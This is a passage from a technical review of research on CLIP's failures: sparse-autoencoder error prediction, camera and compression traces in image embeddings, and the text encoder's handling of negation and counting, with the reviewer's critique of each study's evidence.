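Two of the baselines, SSL and SuperMentor, train a network on the images. The table shows the percentage of ViT-B/16 cases that each method assigned to the correct one of the four categories. It also includes results for versions of FailSAE that lack a component.

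| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL | 82.9 | 71.3 | 70.7 |
| SuperMentor | 86.4 | 74.7 | 72.5 |
| Raw embeddings, no autoencoder | 80.7 | 68.7 | 63.5 |
| FailSAE without stage 3 | 85.8 | 71.0 | 66.5 |
| FailSAE without stage 2 | 87.0 | 72.1 | 70.1 |
| FailSAE | 88.0 | 76.3 | 73.0 |

FailSAE leads SuperMentor by only half a point on ImageNet. It does better at the simpler task of telling right labels from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.814 against 0.776. Two other baselines, both versions of ORCA, a method that scores human-written concepts, attempt only this simpler task and do much worse on ImageNet, with AUCs of about 0.60.

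FailSAE scores 88.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 overall, but only 66.3 per cent when its recognition rates for the four categories are averaged with equal weight. The overall figure is higher because the system does better on the more common categories.

Sparse features appear to help, beating the raw embeddings by 2 to 5 points when the autoencoder is frozen after stage 1. But they also give the network a much wider input, 49,152 numbers instead of several hundred, so a random expansion of the same width would have been a useful control. On ImageNet, most of the gain over raw embeddings comes from stage 3, when the autoencoder also learns from error labels and so no longer describes only CLIP.

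The test set also uses the same kinds of corruption and attack as the training set, so the scores don't show how FailSAE would handle an unfamiliar one.

The features give fairly general information about errors. Ma and colleagues listed the 1,000 features that were active on the most images and separated those tied to particular classes from those that fire across many. They found 703 tied to classes when CLIP was right and 586 when it was wrong on ordinary images. The drop could be a cause of the errors or a sign that the images were hard to recognise.

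The system can sometimes correct CLIP's errors. When an attack places a disruptive patch on an image, Ma and colleagues slide a mask across the image until FailSAE predicts with high confidence that CLIP's answer is right. This corrected 81.2 per cent of the ImageNet errors caused by such patches. They also tried removing features linked to the wrong label. In the one example they describe, this changed CLIP's answer from "automobile" to "truck", but they give no success rate for the method.

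### What a dictionary leaves out or misplaces

All of these methods depend on how well the autoencoder represents CLIP. The 16-feature autoencoder that Morelli and colleagues used left 22 per cent of the variance in the embeddings unexplained. Joseph and colleagues' autoencoders, with 64 active features, left 17 to 32 per cent unexplained, depending on the layer. The unexplained variance may be mostly noise, or it may contain the rare detail behind a particular error. Dreyer and colleagues' removal test shows that the explained part is still enough to predict the effect of many edits.

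Fine-tuning can also make a dictionary unusable. After ordinary fine-tuning, the autoencoder from the original CLIP reconstructed the new embeddings worse than a constant average would have, so its features could no longer explain the model. Anyone who fine-tunes CLIP without a penalty like the one above needs to train a new autoencoder before relying on the old feature names.

Even a well-reconstructed feature may not describe what is in the patches where it fires. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this by cutting two overlapping crops from an image, one patch apart. The patches in the overlap have identical pixels, but their positions and surroundings differ slightly. If a feature responds to local content, it should fire in the same places both times. The team compared the two activation maps $M_1$ and $M_2$ with the earth mover's distance (EMD), which measures how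 far one map's activity must move to match the other. Averaged over the feature's five strongest images, the score is

$$\mathrm{CDS}=\frac{1}{5D}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\mathrm{EMD}\bigl(M_1^{(m)},M_2^{(m)}\bigr),$$

where $D$ is the diagonal of the overlap.

Most features had low scores. The others, the context-dependent features, made up 29 per cent of the dictionary for ViT-B/16, 15 per cent for ViT-L/14 and 32 per cent for the version of ViT-L/14 that takes larger images. They tend to fire on outlier tokens, a few patches with unusually large activations that often lie in plain background and store information about the whole image. A map of such a feature might highlight a patch of empty sky, and someone could wrongly conclude that CLIP was relying on the sky.

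Ro and colleagues then removed each group from the patch tokens and trained new linear probes. The table shows ImageNet accuracy, followed by a score for labelling every pixel in a scene (higher is better).

| Model | All features | Context-dependent removed | Local removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 74.8 / 25.9 | 75.5 / 26.0 | 64.9 / 11.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 80.8 / 26.7 | 81.3 / 26.4 | 78.3 / 13.9 |
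| ViT-L/14, larger images | 80.7 / 24.9 | 82.1 / 24.0 | 82.9 / 15.5 |

Local features are clearly essential for labelling pixels. The context-dependent features also carry some useful information, since the larger models still classify well without the local group. However, the local group is two to six times as large, so removing it would probably do more damage anyway, and the comparison includes no random groups of matching size. The study also gives some support for using sparse features, because the dictionary allowed the team to separate these two kinds of information.

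### Whether CLIP needs a dictionary at all

Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders because a network's own neurons seem hard to interpret. For example, a single neuron may respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped produce. He had also worked on the 2021 study of CLIP's Spider-Man neuron.

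Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, retrained InceptionV1, the image classifier behind the best-known examples, with later improvements to its architecture. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original, but 99 to 100 per cent were easy to interpret in the retrained version, which had the same size and training data. He suggests that most neurons that seem to respond to several unrelated things started with one and expanded from it. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

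He estimates that about 90 per cent of the responses he examined in Qwen3-32B, a language model, have one main function, and that 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A neuron's positive and negative sides count as separate responses. He calls these audits preliminary and says that the numbers depend on what counts as "one thing". Neither InceptionV1 nor Qwen3-32B is a CLIP model.

If he is right about CLIP too, much of the work in this area is more indirect than it needs to be. A researcher could directly suppress the neurons that respond to writing, without introducing reconstruction error or having to retrain a dictionary.

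The evidence from CLIP mostly favours sparse features so far. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) used a large user study to build a benchmark that measures whether a unit responds to one recognisable thing. Sparse autoencoders improved the scores considerably. Pach and colleagues also changed LLaVA's answers by editing features in its CLIP encoder. Joseph and colleagues' Waterbirds results also favour sparse features, since suppressing entries of the original vectors brought no improvement.

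That last comparison doesn't quite test Cammarata's claim, because what Joseph and colleagues call neurons are coordinates of the running sum that every layer adds to. Nothing in CLIP's design gives a single coordinate its own meaning. The units inside the MLPs are a better match for the neurons Cammarata describes. A fair test would use the same labelled images to choose MLP neurons and sparse features in the same CLIP model, suppress each set separately, and compare the results on the same attacked photographs.

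## Traces of the camera in image embeddings

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) probed image embeddings for things that captions rarely mention, such as the kind of camera that took a picture or how strongly software had compressed the file. They then tested whether this information changes what an encoder recognises. In most of the cases so far, researchers instead started from a known failure and looked for its cause.

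The study covered 47 frozen encoders. Of these, 24 are contrastive models trained on images and captions, including the original CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. Another 11 are supervised classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, and 12 are self-supervised models such as DINOv2, which learn from images alone.

### Probing for twelve properties

The team trained a linear probe for each property in the table.

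| Property | Classes | Chance, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression (three quality levels, two ways of storing colour) | 6 | 16.7 |
| Sharpening | 3 | 33.3 |
| Resizing (original, half or double size) | 3 | 33.3 |
| Interpolation (the formula for computing pixels when resizing) | 4 | 25.0 |
| Camera manufacturer | 9 | 11.1 |
| Camera model | 88 | 1.1 |
| Smartphone model | 12 | 8.3 |
| Smartphone or other camera | 2 | 50.0 |
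| Exposure time | 16 | 6.3 |
| Aperture | 17 | 5.9 |
| ISO speed (the sensor's sensitivity to light) | 16 | 6.3 |
| Focal length | 13 | 7.7 |

For the first four properties, the team processed pictures from ImageNet and iNaturalist and chose each training picture's setting at random, so that its content was unrelated to the setting. On ImageNet, the best contrastive encoders exceeded 80 per cent accuracy for compression, sharpening and resizing. Interpolation was the hardest to predict, but the best models still did well above chance. Some supervised models, especially ConvNeXt models, came close to the contrastive ones, and self-supervised models generally did worst.

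The other eight properties need more care because they can't be randomised after a photograph has been taken. The team downloaded 356,459 photographs from Flickr along with the camera settings stored in the files. These settings could be guessed from a picture's content, because photographers tend to use a high ISO speed at night and long lenses for birds. To limit this, the team took at most ten pictures per photographer per month and kept the photographers in the training and test sets separate. They also covered at least 90 per cent of each picture with a central mask. With that much hidden, every encoder's accuracy at recognising ImageNet classes fell almost to chance.

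Most contrastive encoders could still tell smartphone pictures from others more than 70 per cent of the time, but the SigLIP models did much worse. Finer distinctions were harder for all encoders. Accuracy stayed below 10 per cent for the 88 camera models and below 20 per cent for exposure, aperture and ISO speed.

The mask hides objects better than it hides lighting. A dark border still suggests a night scene, so a probe may partly infer the ISO speed from darkness. Accuracy was higher without the mask, which the team attributes to links between content and camera settings. But the mask also hides most of the pixels that carry the trace, which may explain some of the difference.

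### When processing agrees or disagrees with the class

A probe can succeed even if compression or sharpening has no effect on recognition, so Ramos and colleagues tested for an effect. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the labelled images most similar to a query and picks their most common class, and controlled which labelled images had the same processing as the query.

A simple approximation shows why the arrangement matters. Suppose the similarity between a query $q$ and a labelled image $x$ is

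$$\mathrm{sim}(q,x)\approx c(q,x)+b\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{same processing}],$$

where $c$ is the similarity of their content and $b$ is a bonus for matching processing. If every labelled image gets the bonus, or none does, the ranking stays the same. The ranking changes systematically only if the bonus depends on the class.

| Labelled images processed like the query | Expected effect | Observed accuracy |
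|---|---|---|
| All | None | Baseline |
| None | None | Usually slightly below baseline |
| A random share | Some noise | Usually slightly below baseline |
| Only those of the query's class | Right class moves up | Higher in sensitive models |
| Only those of other classes | Wrong classes move up | Lower in sensitive models |

Suppose the best match from the right class has a content similarity of 0.62, the best match from a wrong class has 0.60, and shared processing adds $b = 0.05$. The right class wins by 0.02 in the baseline and by 0.07 if only its images share the query's processing, but it loses by 0.03 if only the wrong classes' images do. An ordinary robustness test would miss almost all of this effect because it processes all the test images differently from the training images.

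JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. Contrastive encoders were the most sensitive, supervised ConvNeXt models were second, and self-supervised encoders were the least sensitive. Ramos and colleagues show that, for one query to a contrastive ConvNeXt model, four of the ten nearest images belonged to the right class in the baseline. This rose to eight when the compression agreed with the class and fell to two when it disagreed.

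That query is probably a striking example. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, reports the average gap in accuracy between agreement and disagreement. For a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet, the gap was 2.7 points for compression and 4.2 for resizing. Contrastive models generally have larger gaps. These gaps depend on an artificial setup, since the team had to know the right answer for each query to decide how to process the labelled images.

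The test compares images with other images, but CLIP's zero-shot classification compares one image with several captions, so a camera trace can change the answer only if it raises one caption's score more than another's. Neither study's agree-or-disagree test measures this difference.

### One scene, two cameras

The team built a similar test for cameras by photographing 730 scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, from the same angle and with automatic settings. Given one photograph, the encoder must find the other photograph of the same scene among pictures of different scenes. Those pictures come from either the query's type of camera or the matching photograph's. Because the team photographed every scene with both types, switching between them changes the camera but not the subjects.

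All the encoders did worse when the other pictures came from the query's type of camera. A contrastive model that otherwise ranked the query's partner first almost every time could then do so less than 85 per cent of the time, even though the two show nearly the same view. Some of the older cameras date from the 2000s, so people may well be able to see differences in colour or noise too.

Correlations between image processing and class also arise when no experimenter introduces them. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) studied ten encoders for microscope images of tissue. Each laboratory stains and scans tissue in its own way. A linear classifier using the embeddings of one encoder, Phikon-v2, identified which of five medical centres an image came from with 99.3 per cent accuracy, and which of five cancer types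 it showed with 83.0 per cent.

They then checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from when a nearest-neighbour classifier got the cancer type wrong. If the centre made no difference, a fifth of these neighbours would come from the query's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95 per cent of the closest ones did. Phikon-v2 is a self-supervised model and not a version of CLIP, so self-supervised training does not reliably protect against traces as strong as a laboratory's stain.

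*Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) reports that barely visible differences in JPEG compression can also change the ranking of generative vision-language models with similar scores.

### Why contrastive encoders are more sensitive

Ramos and colleagues suspected that CLIP's embeddings keep traces of cameras and image processing because CLIP is trained with little augmentation, the random alteration of training images. Self-supervised methods change colours and blur images heavily, which teaches an encoder to ignore such differences. The team trained ViT-B/32 CLIP models on about 15 million captioned photographs, with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring. Augmentation greatly reduced both the accuracy of the processing probes and the effect of processing on recognition. It also made the camera probes less accurate, but less consistently.

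*Invisible Shortcuts* adds an explanation based on training data. In LAION, a large web collection, photos with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land. Traces of the lens can therefore help a model match images with captions, much as water helps it recognise waterbirds. Self-supervised models train without labels or captions, so they can't learn such correlations, but a trace can still help them match two altered views of the same image.

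Stojnić and colleagues measured such links with Cramér's V, which is 0 for unrelated categories and 1 for a perfect association. Between JPEG settings and class labels, it was 0.047 in the standard ImageNet and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k, and models trained on the larger set were more sensitive to these settings. Both values are tiny, and with the standard formula, randomly shuffled settings would give about 0.03 in a dataset of 1.28 million images and 1,000 classes. The two datasets also differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself.

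The controlled experiments are much better. The team assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class and compressed each image using its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random setting otherwise. At $p=100$ per cent, knowing the setting narrows 1,000 classes to about 45, so it is a useful shortcut. As $p$ rose, ResNet-50 models trained on these images became more sensitive to compression. When the correlation was strong, they also got worse at classifying ordinary images. Traces of resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture became easier to read too, which suggests that the models had learned to use fine pixel detail in general. Two vision transformers showed the same pattern.

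Researchers trained models with CLIP's loss on three LAION subsets of 6.4 million images each, which differed in how strongly caption topics correlated with camera settings (Cramér's V of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396). Training on the subset with the strongest correlation consistently produced the largest effect of camera type on retrieval.

However, a model can probably encode traces without correlation. The team also trained a model on pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, all compressed with the same settings. A probe on this model recognised JPEG settings 29.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent by chance. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the generator reproduces traces from its training data. A simpler possibility is that a model trained with constant compression never learns to ignore compression. In the controlled experiment at $p=0$, by contrast, each class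 appeared with many settings, and the probe's accuracy fell almost to chance.

Some models do not fit either account well. SigLIP is trained on captions without heavy augmentation, yet it encodes less about compression and cameras than CLIP. All the SigLIP models in the study were trained on the WebLI dataset, which may have weaker correlations, but neither paper measured them. Among supervised models, ConvNeXt is much more sensitive than the vision transformers, although both were trained on ImageNet-21k. So architecture or training details must also matter.

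### Two ways to reduce the effect

One repair is to add the colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring during training. The other leaves the encoder frozen and transforms its embeddings with a linear layer $f$, much as LABCLIP transforms captions with a matrix. To train this layer, the team recompressed ImageNet pictures, which provides JPEG labels for free, and alternated between two steps:

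1. Train a linear classifier $h$ to predict the JPEG setting from $f(x)$.
2. Freeze $h$ and train $f$ to make that prediction fail.

Write $z_i=f(x_i)$ for the transformed embedding of image $i$ and $m_i$ for its JPEG setting. For $N$ images, the loss in step 2 is

$$\mathcal L=-\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i\log\sigma(z_i\cdot x_i/\tau)-\frac{\beta}{N^2}\sum_{\substack{i\ne j\\ m_i=m_j}}\log\sigma(-z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)+\frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_i\mathrm{KL}\bigl(u\,\Vert\,h(z_i)\bigr).$$

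The first term keeps each embedding close to the original, and the second pushes apart images with the same compression. The third is smallest when $h$ gives every setting the same probability $u$. Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\tau$ is a temperature, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ weight the terms.

The table shows results for ResNet-50. Each gap is the difference in percentage points between agreement and disagreement or, in the camera test, between the two sets of distracting pictures.

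| Repair | ImageNet accuracy, per cent | JPEG probe, per cent | JPEG gap | Resizing gap | Camera gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 37.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Augmentation | 77.3 | 30.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Linear layer | 77.2 | 31.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5 | 24.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Each repair lowers accuracy by about one point, and using both lowers it by 1.7 points, so the abstract's claim that the repairs do not sacrifice performance is slightly overstated. On released models, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, the linear layer reduced sensitivity, and nearest-neighbour accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. The linear layer also takes less compute than augmentation, which requires retraining the encoder. Anyone using it with CLIP should check that the transformed image embeddings still match captions, because these measurements involve only images.

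The linear layer also often improved accuracy on corrupted images, artistic renderings and sketches, especially for contrastive models, but it sometimes hurt DINOv2. Augmentation raised ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches from 26.4 to 30.0 per cent. Training on greyscale pictures could directly help with sketches, so this gain is not clear evidence that removing camera traces improves recognition.

### Readable but harmless traces

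Some properties can be read from an embedding without noticeably affecting predictions. Interpolation is the clearest example. It could be identified from the best encoders' embeddings well above chance, but its effect on classification was mostly insignificant. The same was true of compression after both repairs. A new probe still recognised the JPEG setting 24.7 per cent of the time, but ResNet-50's accuracy differed by only 0.3 points depending on whether the compression matched the class.

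A probe can detect a camera trace that has little effect on cosine similarity, because a probe can give a large weight to a small signal and cosine similarity cannot. If a trace makes up a tenth of an embedding's length, two images with the same trace gain only about $0.1^2=0.01$ in similarity from it, which is enough to change a close decision but not most decisions.

Probe accuracy also did not reliably indicate harm in the LAION experiment. Stronger correlations increased the effect of camera type on retrieval, but the probe results were inconclusive.

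### Detecting generated images

Sensitivity to fine pixel detail can help distinguish photographs from generated images, and CLIP's embeddings work well for this task. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that camera and processing traces are part of the reason. In their test, the ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet averaged only 57.3 per cent accuracy, and the versions trained with strong JPEG correlations did better. Removing the traces might therefore make an encoder less useful for forensics.

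Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026), in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, point to more visible cues. Their CLIP-based detectors gave higher "synthetic" scores to clean, carefully composed and polished pictures, and lower ones to pictures taken in messier conditions. They also cite earlier work in which CLIP-based detectors kept working after resizing and compression, which often destroy the faint traces that other detectors rely on. Their own evidence is a set of correlations between detector scores and descriptions, so it does not rule out that camera traces also contribute.

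## Negation, counting and word order in the text encoder

CLIP's text encoder fits a whole caption into one vector. If it loses the word "no" or the order of the nouns in doing so, some of CLIP's failures may begin before the model compares the caption with any image.

### Rebuilding captions from their embeddings

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, measured how much of a caption can be recovered from its embedding. They froze several text encoders and, for each one, trained the language model T5 to reconstruct captions from their embeddings alone. The training captions came from the web. The 18,100 test captions combined words at random, as in "a crab lifting a rhino", so that T5 couldn't guess them from which words usually go together.

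The table shows the percentage of rebuilt captions that matched the original exactly. RoBERTa-CLIP is a CLIP model whose text encoder was first trained on ordinary text. All the models except ViT-L/14 are size ViT-B/32.

| Type of caption | CLIP | CLIP ViT-L/14 | NegCLIP | RoBERTa-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an orange cat | 38.2 | 81.8 | 42.2 | 17.0 |
| a cat and a dog | 13.4 | 48.4 | 52.8 | 47.6 |
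| a cat chasing a dog | 6.6 | 37.2 | 39.4 | 48.8 |
| a cat to the left of a dog | 6.2 | 17.8 | 36.2 | 34.0 |
| an orange cat and a brown dog | 17.8 | 23.6 | 35.6 | 24.0 |
| two cats | 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| a cat that is not yawning | 6.8 | 7.8 | 14.2 | 58.4 |

A single vector can hold the information in such captions. When the team trained a T5 encoder specifically to make captions recoverable, the decoder rebuilt 92.9 per cent of them, excluding those with numbers or negations.

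To test whether the losses matter for images, the team collected 600 pairs of photographs whose captions differ by one word, such as "a person before opening an umbrella" and "a person after opening an umbrella". ViT-L/14 had to match both captions to the right photographs, which guessing would fail to do 75 per cent of the time. The model failed 96 per cent of the time when the decoder had failed on at least one caption of a pair, and still failed 59 per cent of the time when the decoder had rebuilt both.

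The paper concludes that recovery is necessary but not sufficient for good matching. "Necessary" is too strong, because in the reverse task, choosing the right caption for each photograph, the model succeeded on 17 per cent of the pairs where recovery had failed. The figures also pool six types of caption, and some types, such as spatial relations, may be hard for the decoder for one reason and for CLIP for another.

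### What a failed reconstruction leaves open

A successful reconstruction is much better evidence than a failed one. Let $X$ be the caption, $Y$ its embedding and $q$ the decoder. Then

$$H(X\mid Y)\le \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log q(X\mid Y)\bigr].$$

The left side is the uncertainty about the caption that remains once the embedding is known, and the right side is the decoder's average loss. A small loss means that little information is missing, but a large loss may mean that the information is missing or that the decoder is bad at extracting it.

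These failures may come from the decoder. Web captions contain few numbers and negations, so the decoder had few examples to learn from. Exact matching also counts some outputs as failures even though the number is right, as when the decoder wrote "three of shrimp" from CLIP's embedding of "three shrimps". Finally, the decoder rebuilt only 23.6 per cent of captions like "an orange cat and a brown dog" from ViT-L/14's embeddings. Koishigarina and colleagues used simpler captions, but they could read which colour belonged to which object from the same model's text embeddings almost perfectly.

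Comparisons between encoders are more informative, because each decoder had the same training. RoBERTa-CLIP's embeddings are the same length as the small CLIP model's, but its decoder recovered "a cat that is not yawning" 58 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the small CLIP model. A decoder trained on web captions can therefore write negations when they are easy to decode from the embedding.

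The success of the colour probes suggests that word-order failures arise mainly because the model doesn't use information that the text encoder has stored. The cause is less clear for relations such as "to the left of". Fine-tuning with hard negatives raised their recovery from 6 to 36 per cent, which suggests that the original encoder stored them poorly.

Kwon, Min and Sohn (2025) turned this kind of probe into a training method in *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions*. During fine-tuning, one loss trains the text encoder so that a frozen decoder can use a caption's embedding to write a different caption of the same image. A second loss brings the embeddings of paraphrases closer together. Their model, READ-CLIP, averaged 64.1 per cent on five benchmarks of relations and word order, compared with 52.0 for CLIP and 59.6 for NegCLIP.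 But the best earlier method reached 62.4, and READ-CLIP also trains on hard negatives, so the new losses probably account for only a small part of the 12-point gain over CLIP.

### "A dog" and "no dog"

A small calculation shows how CLIP can register the word "no" and still ignore it. Give each embedding three numbers: one for dogs, one for what nearly all photographs have in common, and one for negation. A photograph of a dog on a beach and one of the empty beach might then be

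$$x_{\text{dog}}=(0.30,\,0.95,\,0),\qquad x_{\text{empty}}=(0.10,\,0.99,\,0).$$

All the vectors have length 1, apart from rounding, so cosine similarity is just the dot product.

| Caption embedding | Dog on the beach | Empty beach |
|---|---|---|
| "a dog" = (1, 0, 0) | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| "no dog" = (0.95, 0, 0.31) | 0.285 | 0.095 |
| a better "no dog" = (−0.80, 0.30, 0.52) | 0.05 | 0.22 |

With the first version of "no dog", a search for that phrase ranks the photograph of the dog first, with a similarity of 0.285 against 0.095 for the empty beach. CLIP also misclassifies the empty beach. It multiplies the beach's similarities by 100, giving 10 for "a dog" and 9.5 for "no dog", and the softmax assigns 62 per cent to "a dog". A linear probe could still tell the two captions apart perfectly from the third number, which doesn't affect the comparison with the images because both images have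 a zero there.

The better version changes the sign of the dog number, so dogs in a photograph now lower the score. The second number raises the score for all photographs, enough for "no dog" to beat "a dog" on the empty beach. *SpaceVLM* (2025) argues that a single embedding can't represent negation no matter how much data a model trains on, and Kang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their impossibility argument. The example shows that one vector can represent negation for one object, although doing so for thousands of objects may be much harder.

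### NegBench

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, the main benchmark for failures with negation. It has about 79,000 examples from photographs, videos, chest X-rays and generated images. In one task, a model searches for images using captions that mention what is absent. In the other, it chooses among four captions that differ in what they describe as present or absent.

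On the four-way questions, most CLIP models scored near the 25 per cent expected from guessing. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 did best on photographs from COCO, with 39 per cent. (An appendix table gives 16 per cent for this model on COCO, perhaps for another version of the questions.) Larger models and SigLIP did no better.

On VOC2007, another photograph collection, CLIP chose the right caption 82 per cent of the time when that caption was affirmative, but only 3 per cent of the time when it was negative. Guessing would have scored higher. For a photograph of a motorbike with nobody on it, the right answer is "There is no person in this image", and a wrong one is "This image does not feature a motorbike." A model that matches nouns to the image and ignores negation will choose the wrong caption because it mentions the motorbike.

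To repair this, the team took about 10 million captioned images from CC12M and had a language model edit the captions to mention objects that an object detector had confirmed were absent. They also made multiple-choice examples. The table shows results on COCO in per cent; for the searches, this is the share in which the right image was among the first five.

| CLIP fine-tuned on | Ordinary search | Search with negation | Four-way questions |
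|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| Original CC12M captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| Negated captions | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| Negated captions and multiple choice | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |

Ordinary captions alone produced 6.5 of the 9.8 points gained on search with negation, so the negated captions added only about 3 points. The negated captions made a much bigger difference on the four-way questions. The further gain in the last row is harder to interpret, because the training examples had the same format as the test.

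Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, point out that the search test counts only one image per caption as correct, although many photographs show a kitchen with no person in it. They used a generative model, Qwen3-VL, to check separately whether the top image matched the scene and whether the excluded object was absent. CLIP's top image passed both checks 40 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the version fine-tuned on negated CC12M captions and 53 per cent for NegCLIP.

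Most of that difference arose because NegCLIP was better at finding the scene, not because it handled negation better. Among images that matched the scene, the excluded object was absent 85 per cent of the time for CLIP, 88 per cent for the fine-tuned version and 86 per cent for NegCLIP. CLIP's figure is high probably because most photographs lack any particular object, so even this improved test is a poor measure of whether a model responds correctly to "no".

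### Where the text encoder processes "no"

Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, traced the word through the text encoder. They used pairs such as "There are some giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". While CLIP processed the first caption, they replaced the activation at one layer and one word position with the corresponding activation from the second. If $S_{+}$ and $S_{-}$ are the two captions' normal scores for the image, and $S^{*}$ is the first caption's score after the replacement, the effect is

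$$\frac{S_{+}-S^{*}}{S_{+}-S_{-}}.$$

Suppose the captions score 27 and 24 on a photograph of giraffes. If replacing one activation lowers the first score to 25.5, that activation accounts for half the effect of the negation.

Up to layer 3, nearly all the effect came from the position of the word "no". At layer 4, it began to move to the last two positions. From layer 8, it was concentrated at the last position, from which CLIP takes the caption's embedding. The attention head that responded most selectively to "no" was also in layer 4.

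This tracing used only cases that CLIP answered correctly by a clear margin, about a third of the total. The heads' response to "no" was much the same when CLIP was wrong, so a failure to detect the word doesn't explain the errors. Some errors may come from the images, since CLIP's accuracy was 69 per cent overall but 85 per cent when the object filled at least a tenth of the picture.

Sammani and colleagues later tested whether a linear probe could detect negation in the text encoder. They had a language model negate 4,000 COCO captions, then trained the probe on the encoder's last position to separate the originals from the negated versions. In three CLIP models, the probe was at least 99 per cent accurate at layer 4. It could reach that score just by detecting words like "no" and "without", so the result doesn't show that the encoder represents which object is absent.

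### Steering captions towards negation

The team then used the probe's direction $w$, scaled to length 1, to change the activation $h$ at every layer:

$$h\leftarrow(1-\alpha)h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert w,\qquad \alpha=0.13.$$

With steering, the top image was right for 54.3 per cent of 900 short queries such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier", compared with 44.9 per cent for unmodified CLIP and 53.1 per cent for the CLIP model fine-tuned on negated CC12M captions. With two smaller models as judges, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than steering, so the paper's claim that steering beats every baseline doesn't hold for all its results. On another test with unusual images, steering got eight of ten queries right and unmodified CLIP got six.

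It isn't obvious why steering works. Adding the same vector to every finished caption embedding would favour the same images for "no dog" as for "no cat". In the three-number example, increasing the negation number alone would not change which photograph comes first. Steering at earlier layers could do more, because later layers then process the stronger negation signal together with the noun. The paper reports no comparison with steering along random directions, so it's unclear how much of the gain depends on the negation direction.

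*Not Just What's There* (2026) instead adds a trained module to CLIP that predicts how strongly to push away the content a caption negates. The predicted strength was highest for "no" and lower for phrases such as "may not be". This method is closer to the sign change in the example, because what the module pushes away depends on the caption.

CLIP's failures with negation occur mostly because its text encoder records the negation but does not use it as evidence that the object is absent. The likely reason is that captions usually describe what a picture contains. RoBERTa-CLIP's better recovery and the gains from negated captions both support this explanation. For longer captions that affirm some things and deny others, it is uncertain whether the embedding reliably records which is which.

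### Counting

CLIP also makes little use of numbers. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) addresses this by adding training captions whose numbers match the objects in the image, and a loss that penalises wrong numbers. This raised accuracy on CountBench, a test with two to ten objects, to two or three times the baseline. Careful filtering of the training captions mattered a good deal, because many captions contain a number that doesn't match the count of visible objects.

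*CountCLIP* (2024), a small-scale replication, had a best score of 26.9 per cent, below CLIP's 27.5. It used 2,000 counting images and batches of five, while the original used 200,000 images and batches of 32,768. The result therefore shows that the repair needs more data or larger batches, not that it doesn't work.

*Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) tests counting in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator that encodes prompts with both CLIP and T5, by giving the two text encoders different numbers. Changing either encoder's number from two to four tended to increase the number of objects drawn, but changing it from twelve to twenty-five did not. CLIP's text encoder therefore passes on small numbers in a form the generator can use. For large numbers, the failure could come from the encoders or the generator.

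Other recent work has probed counting in generative models. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a small model to count up to 49 black stones on a Go board. With 50 or more stones, its accuracy fell to zero, although it had learned to count up to 99 characters in text. A linear probe checked each image patch for a stone, and adding up its results still gave the right count for up to 120 stones.

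This shows that the model can detect every stone, but the researchers got the count by adding up the detections themselves. Each stone also filled exactly one patch. CLIP has to put the total into a single vector, which is a different and harder task.

In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026), probes on four generative models could often read the correct count from the internal activations even when the model's answer was wrong. Moving the activations towards the probe's direction for the correct count improved accuracy, while moving them in random directions reduced it. This correction requires knowing the right answer in advance. A more practical method uses a probe to detect likely errors and then has the model try again, which improved accuracy by up to 15.6 points. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) likewise found readable number signals early in the image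 encoder and traced most differences between strong and weak models to their language models.

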